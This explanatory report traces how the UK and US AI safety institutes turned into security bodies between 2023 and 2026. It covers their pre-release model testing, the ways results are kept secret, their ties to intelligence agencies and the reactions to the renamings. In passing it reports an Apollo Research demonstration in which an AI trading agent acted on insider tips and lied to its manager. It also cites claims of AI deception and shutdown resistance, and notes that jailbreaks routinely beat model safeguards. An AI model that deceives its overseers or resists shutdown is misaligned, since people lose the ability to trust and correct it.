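# How the UK and US AI safety institutes became security bodies, 2023–2026

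## The institutes and their security work before the renamings, 2023–2024

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without the power to block a release. The United Kingdom opened the first one on 2 November 2023, at the close of a summit of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes its task as testing the safety of emerging types of AI. The United States announced its own institute the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, when the UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The US body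 is now on its third name.

Before they were renamed, both institutes were already more secretive, and closer to the intelligence agencies, than the word "safety" suggests. Readers need this baseline to judge whether the new names made either body more secretive or drew it closer to the agencies.

### How an institute tests a model

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Under the paper, the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions, so a company can release a model despite a worrying evaluation result. DSIT housed the institute until July 2026, when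 the government scrapped the department and, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported, moved AI policy to the Cabinet Office.

DSIT argued for an independent state tester partly because most evaluations of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. It also argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge, so secrecy was part of the design from the start.

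The institutes' best-known work is the pre-deployment evaluation, a test of a model's abilities and safeguards before its public release. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the institute looked for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power used in training as a rough guide. The company then gives the testers access to a version of the model for a limited period. In autumn 2024, both institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the AI company Anthropic. According to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), staff first ran rough versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that made the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected the prompts and the software, ran the full set of tests, reviewed the results and wrote them up.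 Anthropic saw the initial findings before it released the model.

Many of the tests treat the model as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools instead of answering once. The testers' program sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of every step so far. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes a command. The program runs the command inside a sealed virtual computer, adds the output to the record and sends everything back. This repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. In the cyber tests, the goal is usually to find a "flag", a random string hidden in a target system, so that a program can score the attempt.

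The usual score for such tasks is Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten tries. It is deliberately lenient, since a hacker can often check whether an attack worked and try again. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, solved 45% of the US center's cyber tasks by this measure and 35% on an average single try.

Under the UK institute's plan of October 2024, the depth of testing depends on the results of light automated tests. These take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they suggest a jump in ability, staff add a week or two of manual work and some expert probing. A large jump calls for full red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, and perhaps for an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. This can take several weeks,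 which may be longer than a company can wait before a launch. The results are best read as a lower bound on a model's abilities. The UK and US institutes warned that ordinary users, with more time, would probably find ways to get more out of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than the testers had.

No UK or US law required companies to hand over a model in 2023 or 2024. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made developers of the largest models report the results of their own safety tests to the government, but it gave the government no right to run tests itself. In the UK, the leading companies had pledged priority access to the institute's predecessor, and DSIT wrote only that it would "seek" the same for the institute. At Bletchley, 11 countries and the leading companies agreed to work together on safety testing, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. Such pledges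 can lapse. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test its Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

Dependence on companies' goodwill affects what an institute can publish as well as what it can access. Thurnherr (2025) points out in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that a company that fears for its trade secrets can stop sharing information if no law compels it to share. An institute that publishes too freely may therefore receive less information later.

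### Safety and security

At these institutes, "safety" covers harm from accidents, misuse and loss of control, where human overseers can no longer effectively constrain a system. "Security" concerns harm from an adversary, someone who has a goal and adapts to defences.

Older branches of engineering distinguish safety from security a little differently. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (*Not All anquan Is the Same*), opens with the UK renaming as an example of two words that are not interchangeable. He borrows a rule from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security is about the harm its surroundings may do to the system. The two require different evidence. Safety engineers list hazards and measure failure rates, while security engineers model threats and try to close off paths of attack. Yet a failure in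 either can undo work on the other. A security breach becomes a safety accident when a hacker disables a train's brakes. An attacker who installs a false software update can invalidate a carmaker's safety case, even if the carmaker has a safeguard for every hazard on its list.

For AI models, safety and security overlap most on misuse. When someone asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen, it is a security matter because the person is an adversary, and also a safety matter because the model's output does harm in the world. DSIT's founding paper put misuse under safety. It defined AI safety as the prevention of harms from AI, whether "deliberate or accidental", and AI security as the protection of AI systems from attack, theft and leaks, and it placed both in scope. Testing whether a model can help a hacker was therefore safety work in 2023, though it fits easily under the word "security" today.

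Renaming an institute could, in principle, leave every misuse test unchanged, so the new name alone is weak evidence of any change in the work. An effect is more likely to appear in work on harms that involve no adversary. The founding paper's evaluation priorities included biased outputs, psychological harm to users, and models that deceive their operators or copy themselves. A security institute has less obvious reason to fund work on bias and psychological harm.

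### Four routes to secrecy

Classification is one of four ways a test result can stay out of public view, and it is easy to call a result "classified" when one of the others applies.

Classification is a formal government marking that restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. In Britain, the body that creates a document chooses the marking, from Official through Secret to Top Secret, and outsiders cannot appeal the marking itself. In the United States, officials with authority delegated by the president choose the marking under Executive Order 13526, which was in force in 2023 and 2024. Anyone may request a declassification review and appeal a refusal to an interagency panel. A court can also review the classification in a freedom of information case, though judges usually defer to the agency on national security.

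When someone requests a document under freedom of information law, a public body can refuse by citing an exemption in the statute. Of the ways to withhold a document, this one gives the public the best means of challenge. A British requester can seek an internal review, then complain to the Information Commissioner, then appeal to a tribunal. An American requester can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court, where the judge considers the question afresh. Some exemptions are stronger than others. In the UK, material that comes from or relates to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, is exempt regardless of the public interest in releasing it. A test report that the institute might otherwise have had to release can therefore become exempt partly because GCHQ contributed to it.

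A company and an institute set the terms of contractual confidentiality between themselves, and a member of the public, who is not party to the contract, cannot contest them. The public can again seek the information indirectly through a freedom of information request. A British public body cannot contract out of its duties under the Freedom of Information Act, though the law protects genuine confidences and commercial interests. American law also protects confidential business information, and a government promise of privacy strengthens the company's claim to that protection.

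The simplest and probably most common form of withholding is a decision by the institute's managers or their ministers not to publish. They need not give a reason, and there is no appeal. A legislator can ask questions, and someone can request the document and see whether an exemption applies.

UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) set out the institute's disclosure policy. The institute would keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could game the tests, and publish a "select portion" of its results, with restrictions on "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". A reader who finds a gap in a report cannot tell which of these three reasons explains it.

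### The UK institute's first year

The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. The taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023, the day it published its first progress report. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in the report that when he arrived in June, the department had one researcher working on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

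The same progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), introduced an advisory board with seven initial members. Three came from the national security side of government: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. The other four were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a senior doctor, and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the coming summit. The stated reason for the mix was that several risks from frontier systems "touch areas of national security". Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US center.

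Keast-Butler's advisory seat shows that the head of GCHQ took an interest and had a say, but not that her staff designed tests or saw results. The link outlasted the taskforce. In May 2024 UK AISI still listed Keast-Butler and Collins on its board. UK AISI had also committed in its founding paper to draw on the expertise of "the defence and national security community". GCHQ's link to the institute was therefore public, and it predated the changes of 2025.

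Security was only part of the early programme. The taskforce's partners included Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and the research organisation RAND, but also the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that helped it plan social evaluations. The results the institute released in February 2024 also covered both security and social impacts. On security, it had put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Working with the company Faculty AI, it found that users could break a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting. On social impacts, it told a model about a teenager who liked French and history, and asked for career advice. The model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the teenager had affluent parents and 13% of the time when the parents were less affluent. The institute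 also presented work by a partner, Apollo Research, in which an AI agent running a made-up share portfolio acted on an insider tip 70% of the time and often lied to its manager about it.

These were demonstrations more than measurements, as the institute said of the ones it had staged at the summit. It did not name the models in its own career-advice and microbiology tests, or in its next set of results, published in May 2024. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) described those results as partial and reported that five models from "major labs" were identified only as red, purple, green, blue and yellow. In its own account in October, the institute put the number at four. Readers could not act on a weakness without knowing which model had it, and no company had to answer for its product.

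The institute's tests of models before release were even more private. It had carried out several by October 2024, and the public learned of one through the developer, Anthropic. A June 2024 forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the UK institute had tested a near-final version of that model and shared its results with the US center. The post speculates that the institute's access was shallow, on the assumption that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. Outsiders had little other evidence.

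By its first anniversary, UK AISI had begun to describe itself differently, calling what it had built a world-leading government organisation for "understanding AI threats". It added "security" to its name three months later.

### The US center and the TRAINS taskforce

The US center, by contrast, began at NIST, which is known in large part for technical standards that it drafts openly with industry and universities. NIST is not a regulator or a security agency. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the center at the Bletchley summit, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The center had no standing access to unreleased models until 29 August 2024, when NIST announced voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under these agreements, the center would receive major new models before and after their public release, and would do research with the companies on how to test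 and reduce risks.

In October 2024 a national security memorandum from President Biden made the center the government's main point of contact with AI companies for voluntary safety testing. It also directed the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to develop the ability to run fast classified tests of what models could do in offensive cyber operations.

The center responded within a month by setting up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chaired, on 20 November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members. The Department of Defense took part through the NSA and its office for digital technology and AI. The Energy Department joined with ten national laboratories, and Homeland Security with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The National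 Institutes of Health was the only health body.

The members were to develop new tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The work covered subjects outside what most people mean by AI safety, including nuclear, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". Raimondo called the work "a public safety and national security imperative".

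TRAINS started two months before Biden left office and about seven months before the center dropped the word "safety" from its name, so neither the new government nor the new name brought the NSA formally into the center's work. The new government could still build on the taskforce, which had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026.

### What the joint evaluations showed and left out

On 19 November 2024 the two institutes published their joint evaluation of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December, 13 days after release. Both were much more open than the results published in May, which had used coloured labels in place of model names. The institutes now named the models, described the methods and gave scores alongside those of rival systems. The main results come from NIST's two public summaries,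 *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and from the longer technical reports. A second figure in parentheses is the score of the best comparison model.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US cyber: 40 public tasks | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK cyber: "apprentice" level tasks | 36% (29%) | 36% in the summary, 46% in the full report (46%) |
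| US biology: public multiple-choice questions | Below human experts on three of five question sets | About level with the best comparison models |
| UK biology | Not published | Not published |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| Safeguards | Jailbreaks worked in most cases (US) and routinely (UK) | Not among the areas tested |

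The UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so its score of 36% means it solved five, and one more success would have added seven points. For o1, the summary gives a score of 36% on tasks at that level, but the full report gives 46% (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). With the higher score, o1 matches the best comparison model instead of trailing it. The version of o1 tested also had trouble using its tools and lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version. The institutes disclosed both facts and warned against reading the results as a verdict on whether either model was safe to release.

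Both summaries state that the UK institute "is not publishing its findings" on biology "at this time", and neither gives a reason. The reason could be classification, a confidentiality clause or caution. The argument for caution, as Thurnherr sets it out, is that evaluators need special methods to draw dangerous abilities out of a model, and that a leak of those methods or of the results could guide a malicious person.

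The US center did publish its biology results, but they were less sensitive. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research, and did not test Claude 3.5 Sonnet's knowledge of biological weapons. Neither institute's half of the report shows whether the model could help somebody make such a weapon. The UK institute also kept most of its cyber suite private. Outside experts and its own staff had written 32 of the 47 tasks, and the report describes only a sample. The institute did explain this choice, saying that private tasks can mimic specific kinds of misuse and are less likely to appear in a model's training data, where they would make the test unreliable.

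Neither evaluation covered the social harms named in the founding paper, such as bias or psychological effects on users. The institutes' joint tests were already close to a security agenda, with AI development as the main addition. The companies added little information about the tests. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model, says that both institutes ran tests but that the results are "not included in this report".

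The o1 evaluation also used the new intelligence ties, within a month of when TRAINS launched. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of o1's attempts at the US cyber tasks and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the model might be able to do in real operations. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The NSA's role was small and advisory, and NIST announced it on a public web page.

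At the end of 2024, neither institute had publicly cited classification as a reason for leaving anything out, although the October memorandum had ordered classified cyber testing elsewhere in government. A classified process for the institutes' own tests would be new. Publication was at its highest level so far. Reports named the models and described the methods in detail within weeks of release, though they did not cover UK biology. Fewer reports, longer delays, or entire evaluations left unpublished would mark a decline. GCHQ's director already advised the UK institute and NSA staff already reviewed US test records, so their involvement after 2025 is weak evidence of change. A shift would be clearer if the agencies moved from giving advice to running tests or deciding who sees the results.

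## The UK institute is renamed, February 2025

Peter Kyle, the UK's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of defence and foreign policy officials. The AI Action Summit in Paris had ended three days before. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported that 60 countries, including France, China and India, endorsed the summit's closing declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The UK and the US refused to sign it. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that British officials complained the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about security.

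US Vice President JD Vance had said in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Axios (2025) first reported the British renaming on 13 February and paired Vance's remark with an advance statement from Kyle, who called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress".

### Four official texts

The government explained the change in four documents. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and Kyle's speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, date from the day of the announcement. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, and made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). The documents share whole sentences, which makes their differences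 easy to see.

| Subject | UK government press release | Kyle's speech | Kyle's letter | Kyle's written statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal misuse team with the Home Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Future partner | Future partner | Current partner | Future partner |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
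| Bias and freedom of speech | Institute "will not focus on" them | Staff "are not" working on them | Institute "will not focus on" them | Work "doesn't centre on" them |
| Losing control of AI | No mention | "Catastrophic" | Risks may come "from the models themselves" | Same words as the letter |
| Testing models from any country, open or closed | No mention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing results | No mention | "We can't discuss these results publicly" | No mention | Promise to share research with allies |

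The criminal misuse team was the clearest addition. It was to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, on crimes that AI makes easier, including the creation of child sexual abuse images. The government had said earlier that month that it would outlaw possession of AI tools optimised to make them, and Kyle told his Munich audience that reports of such material had quadrupled in a year. DSIT's founding paper had listed "cyber-criminality" among the institute's subjects in 2023, but the institute had not previously had a team tied to the Home Office.

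The institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, may have begun before Kyle announced it. In Munich, he said that the institute "will collaborate" with Dstl to assess models' dual-use scientific capabilities, meaning knowledge that can serve both ordinary research and weapons. Ten days later he told Onwurah that the institute's staff already "collaborate closely" with Dstl, but his statement to Parliament that same day again described the partnership in the future tense.

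The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends British computer networks, is the closest link to an intelligence agency in any of the four texts. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, a government-backed research partnership, was only a few months old. In each text that names the NCSC, the institute is to build on the centre's "expertise". That describes advice, which GCHQ's director had been giving the institute and its predecessor since 2023. The Dstl arrangement went further, because defence scientists would help assess the models, but Dstl is a research laboratory, not an intelligence agency. None of the four documents gave any partner a say over which models the institute tested or what it published.

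Kyle also said he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing AI models wherever they came from, "open or closed". Open models are ones that anyone can download. DSIT had already included open-source systems in the institute's scope in 2023, so the new element was the emphasis on country of origin. Earlier in the speech, Kyle had briefly mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as a recent example of how suddenly innovation can come.

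### Whether the work changed

Kyle said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", but according to the same release, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute had previously worked on bias, so the two statements could not both be true.

The UK government launched the institute in 2023 with a promise to explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The founding paper made societal impacts one of four priorities for testing. By February 2024, UK AISI had put Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, in charge of a workstream on them. Besides its test of biased career advice, it had repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer models made better pictures but still produced stereotypes. It said then that it was expanding this work. The institute also invited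 grant applications on topics such as social bias in AI systems for transport and the emergency services, according to Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*.

Freedom of speech is odder to exclude, since neither the founding paper nor the 2024 programme listed it. The closest subjects were disinformation and political manipulation. In the US, work on those had become associated with complaints about censorship. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, raised the concern that people might come to see AI safety itself as a censorship issue.

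By 24 February Kyle had made his claim easier to defend. He told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on", and that their work "doesn't centre on" deciding what counts as bias. Bias had never been central to the work, and the joint tests with the US center in late 2024 had left it out. But excluding bias from the institute's remit is different from giving it little time.

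In his speech, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most mental work, would be catastrophic. He made the point more mildly in his letter and written statement, citing a warning in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, that future risks may come from the models and not only from people who misuse them. The press release gave a misleading impression because every risk it lists involves a person with bad intentions. Meyer concluded from the announcement that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at AI "running amok".

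Later lists of the institute's work show that Kyle's claim was mostly right about security and loss of control, but wrong about bias. Asked about the institute in October 2025, the minister Lloyd (2025, *AI Security Institute*) named "risks from autonomous systems" alongside cyber, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse. A later list of research areas from UK AISI includes alignment, which concerns whether AI systems reliably do what people intend, and the control of systems that may not. Some of the societal work also survived, since the list includes AI's influence on people's views and the resilience of society.

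### Classification and publication

None of the four texts mentions classification, and only the speech directly addresses publication. After his instruction to test models from anywhere, Kyle said "we can't discuss these results publicly", without giving a reason, and added that the government would share them with allies.

It is also unclear which results he meant. He can hardly have meant all of them, because he had shared some minutes earlier, telling the audience that attackers could get past the safeguards of every model the institute had tested, and that in 2024 models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. The institute had also published two detailed reports on named American models before Christmas. Kyle may have been thinking of individual results, or only of results on foreign models, which could cause a diplomatic row if announced.

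Even on the narrower reading, Kyle's remark in Munich was stricter than earlier policy because it introduced a category of results that the public would not see. In 2023 DSIT had promised that the institute would "make its work available to the world". By February 2024 the plan was to publish a selection of results. Sharing results with allies was not new, since the founding paper provided for it and the institute had already passed results on Claude to the US center.

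He did not repeat this in full to Parliament. The written statement includes only the part about allies, and the letter to Onwurah includes neither part. Her committee, which scrutinises Kyle's department, put the letter online on 12 March as UK Parliament's *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). The letter explains where the bias work was going, but members who relied on it would not have learned that the minister expected to keep some test results private.

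The institute also edited its website. *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, quotes Politico's list of the changes. The institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" among its reasons for evaluating models, and had removed references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to individual welfare. It had also dropped "public accountability" as a reason for testing, in favour of keeping the public "safe and secure". This last change is the most relevant to secrecy, because DSIT had justified the institute in 2023 partly by the need for "publicly accountable evaluations", and an evaluator can keep people safe without telling them much. However, a reworded web page is weak evidence of how an institute behaves, and its later reports are a better guide.

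### Why the government changed the name

Officials presented the new name as a more accurate label. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants faster adoption of AI, largely agreed but saw little value in the change. Bhatti wrote in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the rebranding "achieves little", because the institute had always dealt mainly with extreme risks such as biological weapons and cyber threats. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using the technology.

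The institute's record before 2025 provides considerable support for this explanation. But the explanation doesn't account for why an accurate name became urgent in the week of the Paris summit, or why ministers made a point of excluding bias from the institute's remit.

Most outside commentators attributed the renaming to American influence. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described it as a move to align with the US, and Meyer wrote of Britain "falling into lockstep" with President Trump. Transformer liked the new focus but told readers to see the renaming primarily as an attempt "to suck up to Trump". Politico found that the website edits matched themes in Vance's speech, according to Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025). Nine months later, Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International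 Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treated the renaming and the UK's decision not to sign the Paris declaration as parts of one turn away from AI safety and towards American priorities.

The case is circumstantial, since no official confirmed it, but it explains both the date and the exclusions. Trump's supporters most disliked AI policy on bias and free speech. Kyle also made a point in Munich of praising US companies for leading on security risks. The word "safety" was already losing support in Washington before Trump returned to office. In 2024 a House of Representatives committee approved a bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, the name he wanted for the US center.

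The weekend before Munich, Kyle told The Times that he still meant to require the leading companies by law to submit their models for testing, and that he was confident Trump would not object, as Transformer reported. A government concerned only with pleasing the White House would have been unlikely to volunteer that. But the law did not follow, and in March 2026 Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, was still asking ministers why they were so reluctant to introduce safety duties through an AI bill.

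Russell saw the renaming as part of a move from "safety" to "growth". British politics matters here as well as American. A Conservative government had founded the institute. Labour, which took office in July 2024, had promised economic growth above all, and the press release mentions growth in its title. Kyle argued in Munich that businesses will only use AI if they trust it, so research into its dangers helps the technology spread. He assured companies that testing was neither a barrier to the market nor a "blocker to innovation".

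On the same day, the government published the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the day before. The two sides agreed to explore using AI to help people find government information and services online. They would also look at scientific research, support for start-ups and the security of AI supply chains. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it provides for Anthropic's existing research with the institute to continue. The department that housed the institute was now seeking to work on public services with a company whose models the institute tested.

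The growth agenda explains how ministers presented the announcement better than it explains why they chose the word "security". DSIT had argued in 2023 that making AI safer would "pave the way for increased adoption", so ministers could have made the same case for growth under the old name. Russell later raised the change of name in the House of Lords, in a question about a planned scheme to relax rules for AI products. Baroness Lloyd answered that the scheme would have safeguards for safety and fundamental rights, but she did not address the name (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 26th March 2026*, 2026).

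In both the speech and the letter, Kyle also cited a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the model abilities that matter most to national security. That trend is a good reason to do more security work, and may well have been behind the Dstl partnership, but it doesn't justify stopping work on bias, which the institute's own study had found in newer image models too.

### The first responses

The strongest objections on the day concerned bias, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, stated them most fully. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes him as calling fast action on criminal misuse "laudable" but being "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias out of the institute's scope. He said this left no clear plan for dealing elsewhere with a range of harms that the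 government had earlier promised to tackle. He cited the International AI Safety Report, which Kyle had also used to support the change, for its finding that AI systems can amplify social biases and cause concrete harm. He also told The Independent that public opinion could turn against AI if the government did nothing, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK.

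The government had no immediate answer when Meyer asked who would now monitor bias. Kyle later told Onwurah by letter that his department would address bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, methods of checking that AI systems are trustworthy. This only partly met Birtwistle's complaint, because neither programme, as Kyle described it, involved government scientists testing the most advanced models for bias, which the institute had begun to do.

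Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told The Independent that the change was a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He said that if the government turned away from the question of what data companies train their models on, the largest internet platforms would decide it themselves, out of public view. Kyle's letter and statement did not address training data.

People who worked on catastrophic risks from AI disagreed about whether the change helped them. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, feared in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the institute would now study only harms with a clear perpetrator. It compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. The group argued that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down, and that a malfunction in a power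 grid or a financial market could be devastating with no attacker involved. This was a fair reading of the press release, but it is hard to reconcile with Kyle's speech. Hogarth also said that day that the institute continued to take seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems".

Transformer took the opposite view from the critics, arguing that the institute was returning to catastrophic risk. It said that people had pushed hard in 2023 to include bias and ethics in AI safety, and that combining the issues had made progress harder because Republicans would block a whole package over the one part they disliked. The newsletter called bias very important but "politically intractable in the near future", and thought it sensible to continue the safety work under a less divisive name. This argument assumes that the new name would protect the work, which nobody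 could know in February 2025.

Some American groups were already making a similar calculation. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared more about the work than about "the title above the door", according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. Varun Krovi, of the Center for AI Safety's political arm, told Tech Brew that controls on chip exports and support for American chip-making would serve both safety and innovation. Sestito doubted that the rebranding would make much difference to regulation, because everything done so far had been "largely ineffective anyway".

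The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, focused on the military connection. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, took the Dstl partnership as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. She considered such use dangerous in itself, because the models have security flaws and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. She welcomed the prospect that the UK institute might investigate these risks, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would give the systems official approval before they were ready. She called for independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

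The government did not reply publicly to Khlaaf. Kyle told Parliament ten days later that the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier AI companies. Those companies gave the institute access voluntarily, so the independence Khlaaf wanted would have required the compulsory testing that Kyle had promised The Times.

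## The US institute is reorganized, January–July 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, in his first week back in office, ending the largest developers' duty to report their safety tests to the government. The revocation did not abolish the US center, as Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, but the center's future was uncertain. On 23 January Trump signed a replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Officials had to review existing AI policies for obstacles to innovation and write a new national plan within 180 days, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*.

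The center faced that review without a leader. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left on 5 February, a year after her appointment (Insurance Journal, 2025). NIST's director had already left. The center's staff were also left out of the Paris summit that month.

### The threat of layoffs

On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST, which had roughly 3,400 employees, was about to dismiss 497 who were on probation. New civil servants are on probation for about a year, during which the government can easily dismiss them. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new, and Axios expected the cuts to gut it.

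The center was probably not singled out. A day later, Axios (2025) could not tell whether officials objected to its work or had chosen the people who were easiest to fire. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball traced the threat to a government-wide memo from Trump's first day, in which the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary staff. This hit newer subjects such as AI hardest, because the people working on them were often recent hires. Ball called the prospect of these firings "an existential threat" to the center, but it passed. NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees in early March, more than half of them from its semiconductor programme and none of them technical staff, according to Axios (2025).

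The center's defenders mainly cited national security and competition with China. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, said the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China". Green-Lowe's group disliked the UK institute's turn from safety to security, but security was probably the argument most likely to persuade a Republican administration.

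Jason Corso, a professor of robotics and computer science at the University of Michigan, compared the administration's talk of American leadership in AI to a Trojan horse that hid the dismantling of federal responsibility and funding. He made the remarks to The Hill, and Biometric Update quoted them.

### New terms for outside researchers

In early March NIST also sent a revised agreement to the members of the center's research consortium, more than 280 organisations including companies, universities and civil society groups. When NIST (2023) first invited them to join, it listed "responsible AI" among the kinds of expertise it wanted.

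Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, describes the new terms, citing a Wired report. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The previous agreement had encouraged them to look for models that discriminate, for example by race, gender or age.

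Biometric Update makes a stronger claim, that NIST instructed scientists to remove all references to the three terms from their objectives. Both accounts are second-hand, but Smith's is more specific about what NIST edited. Removing a skill from a list signals that NIST no longer wants that work. Universities can still study fairness, but a laboratory is likely to leave it out when deciding what to bring to a joint project.

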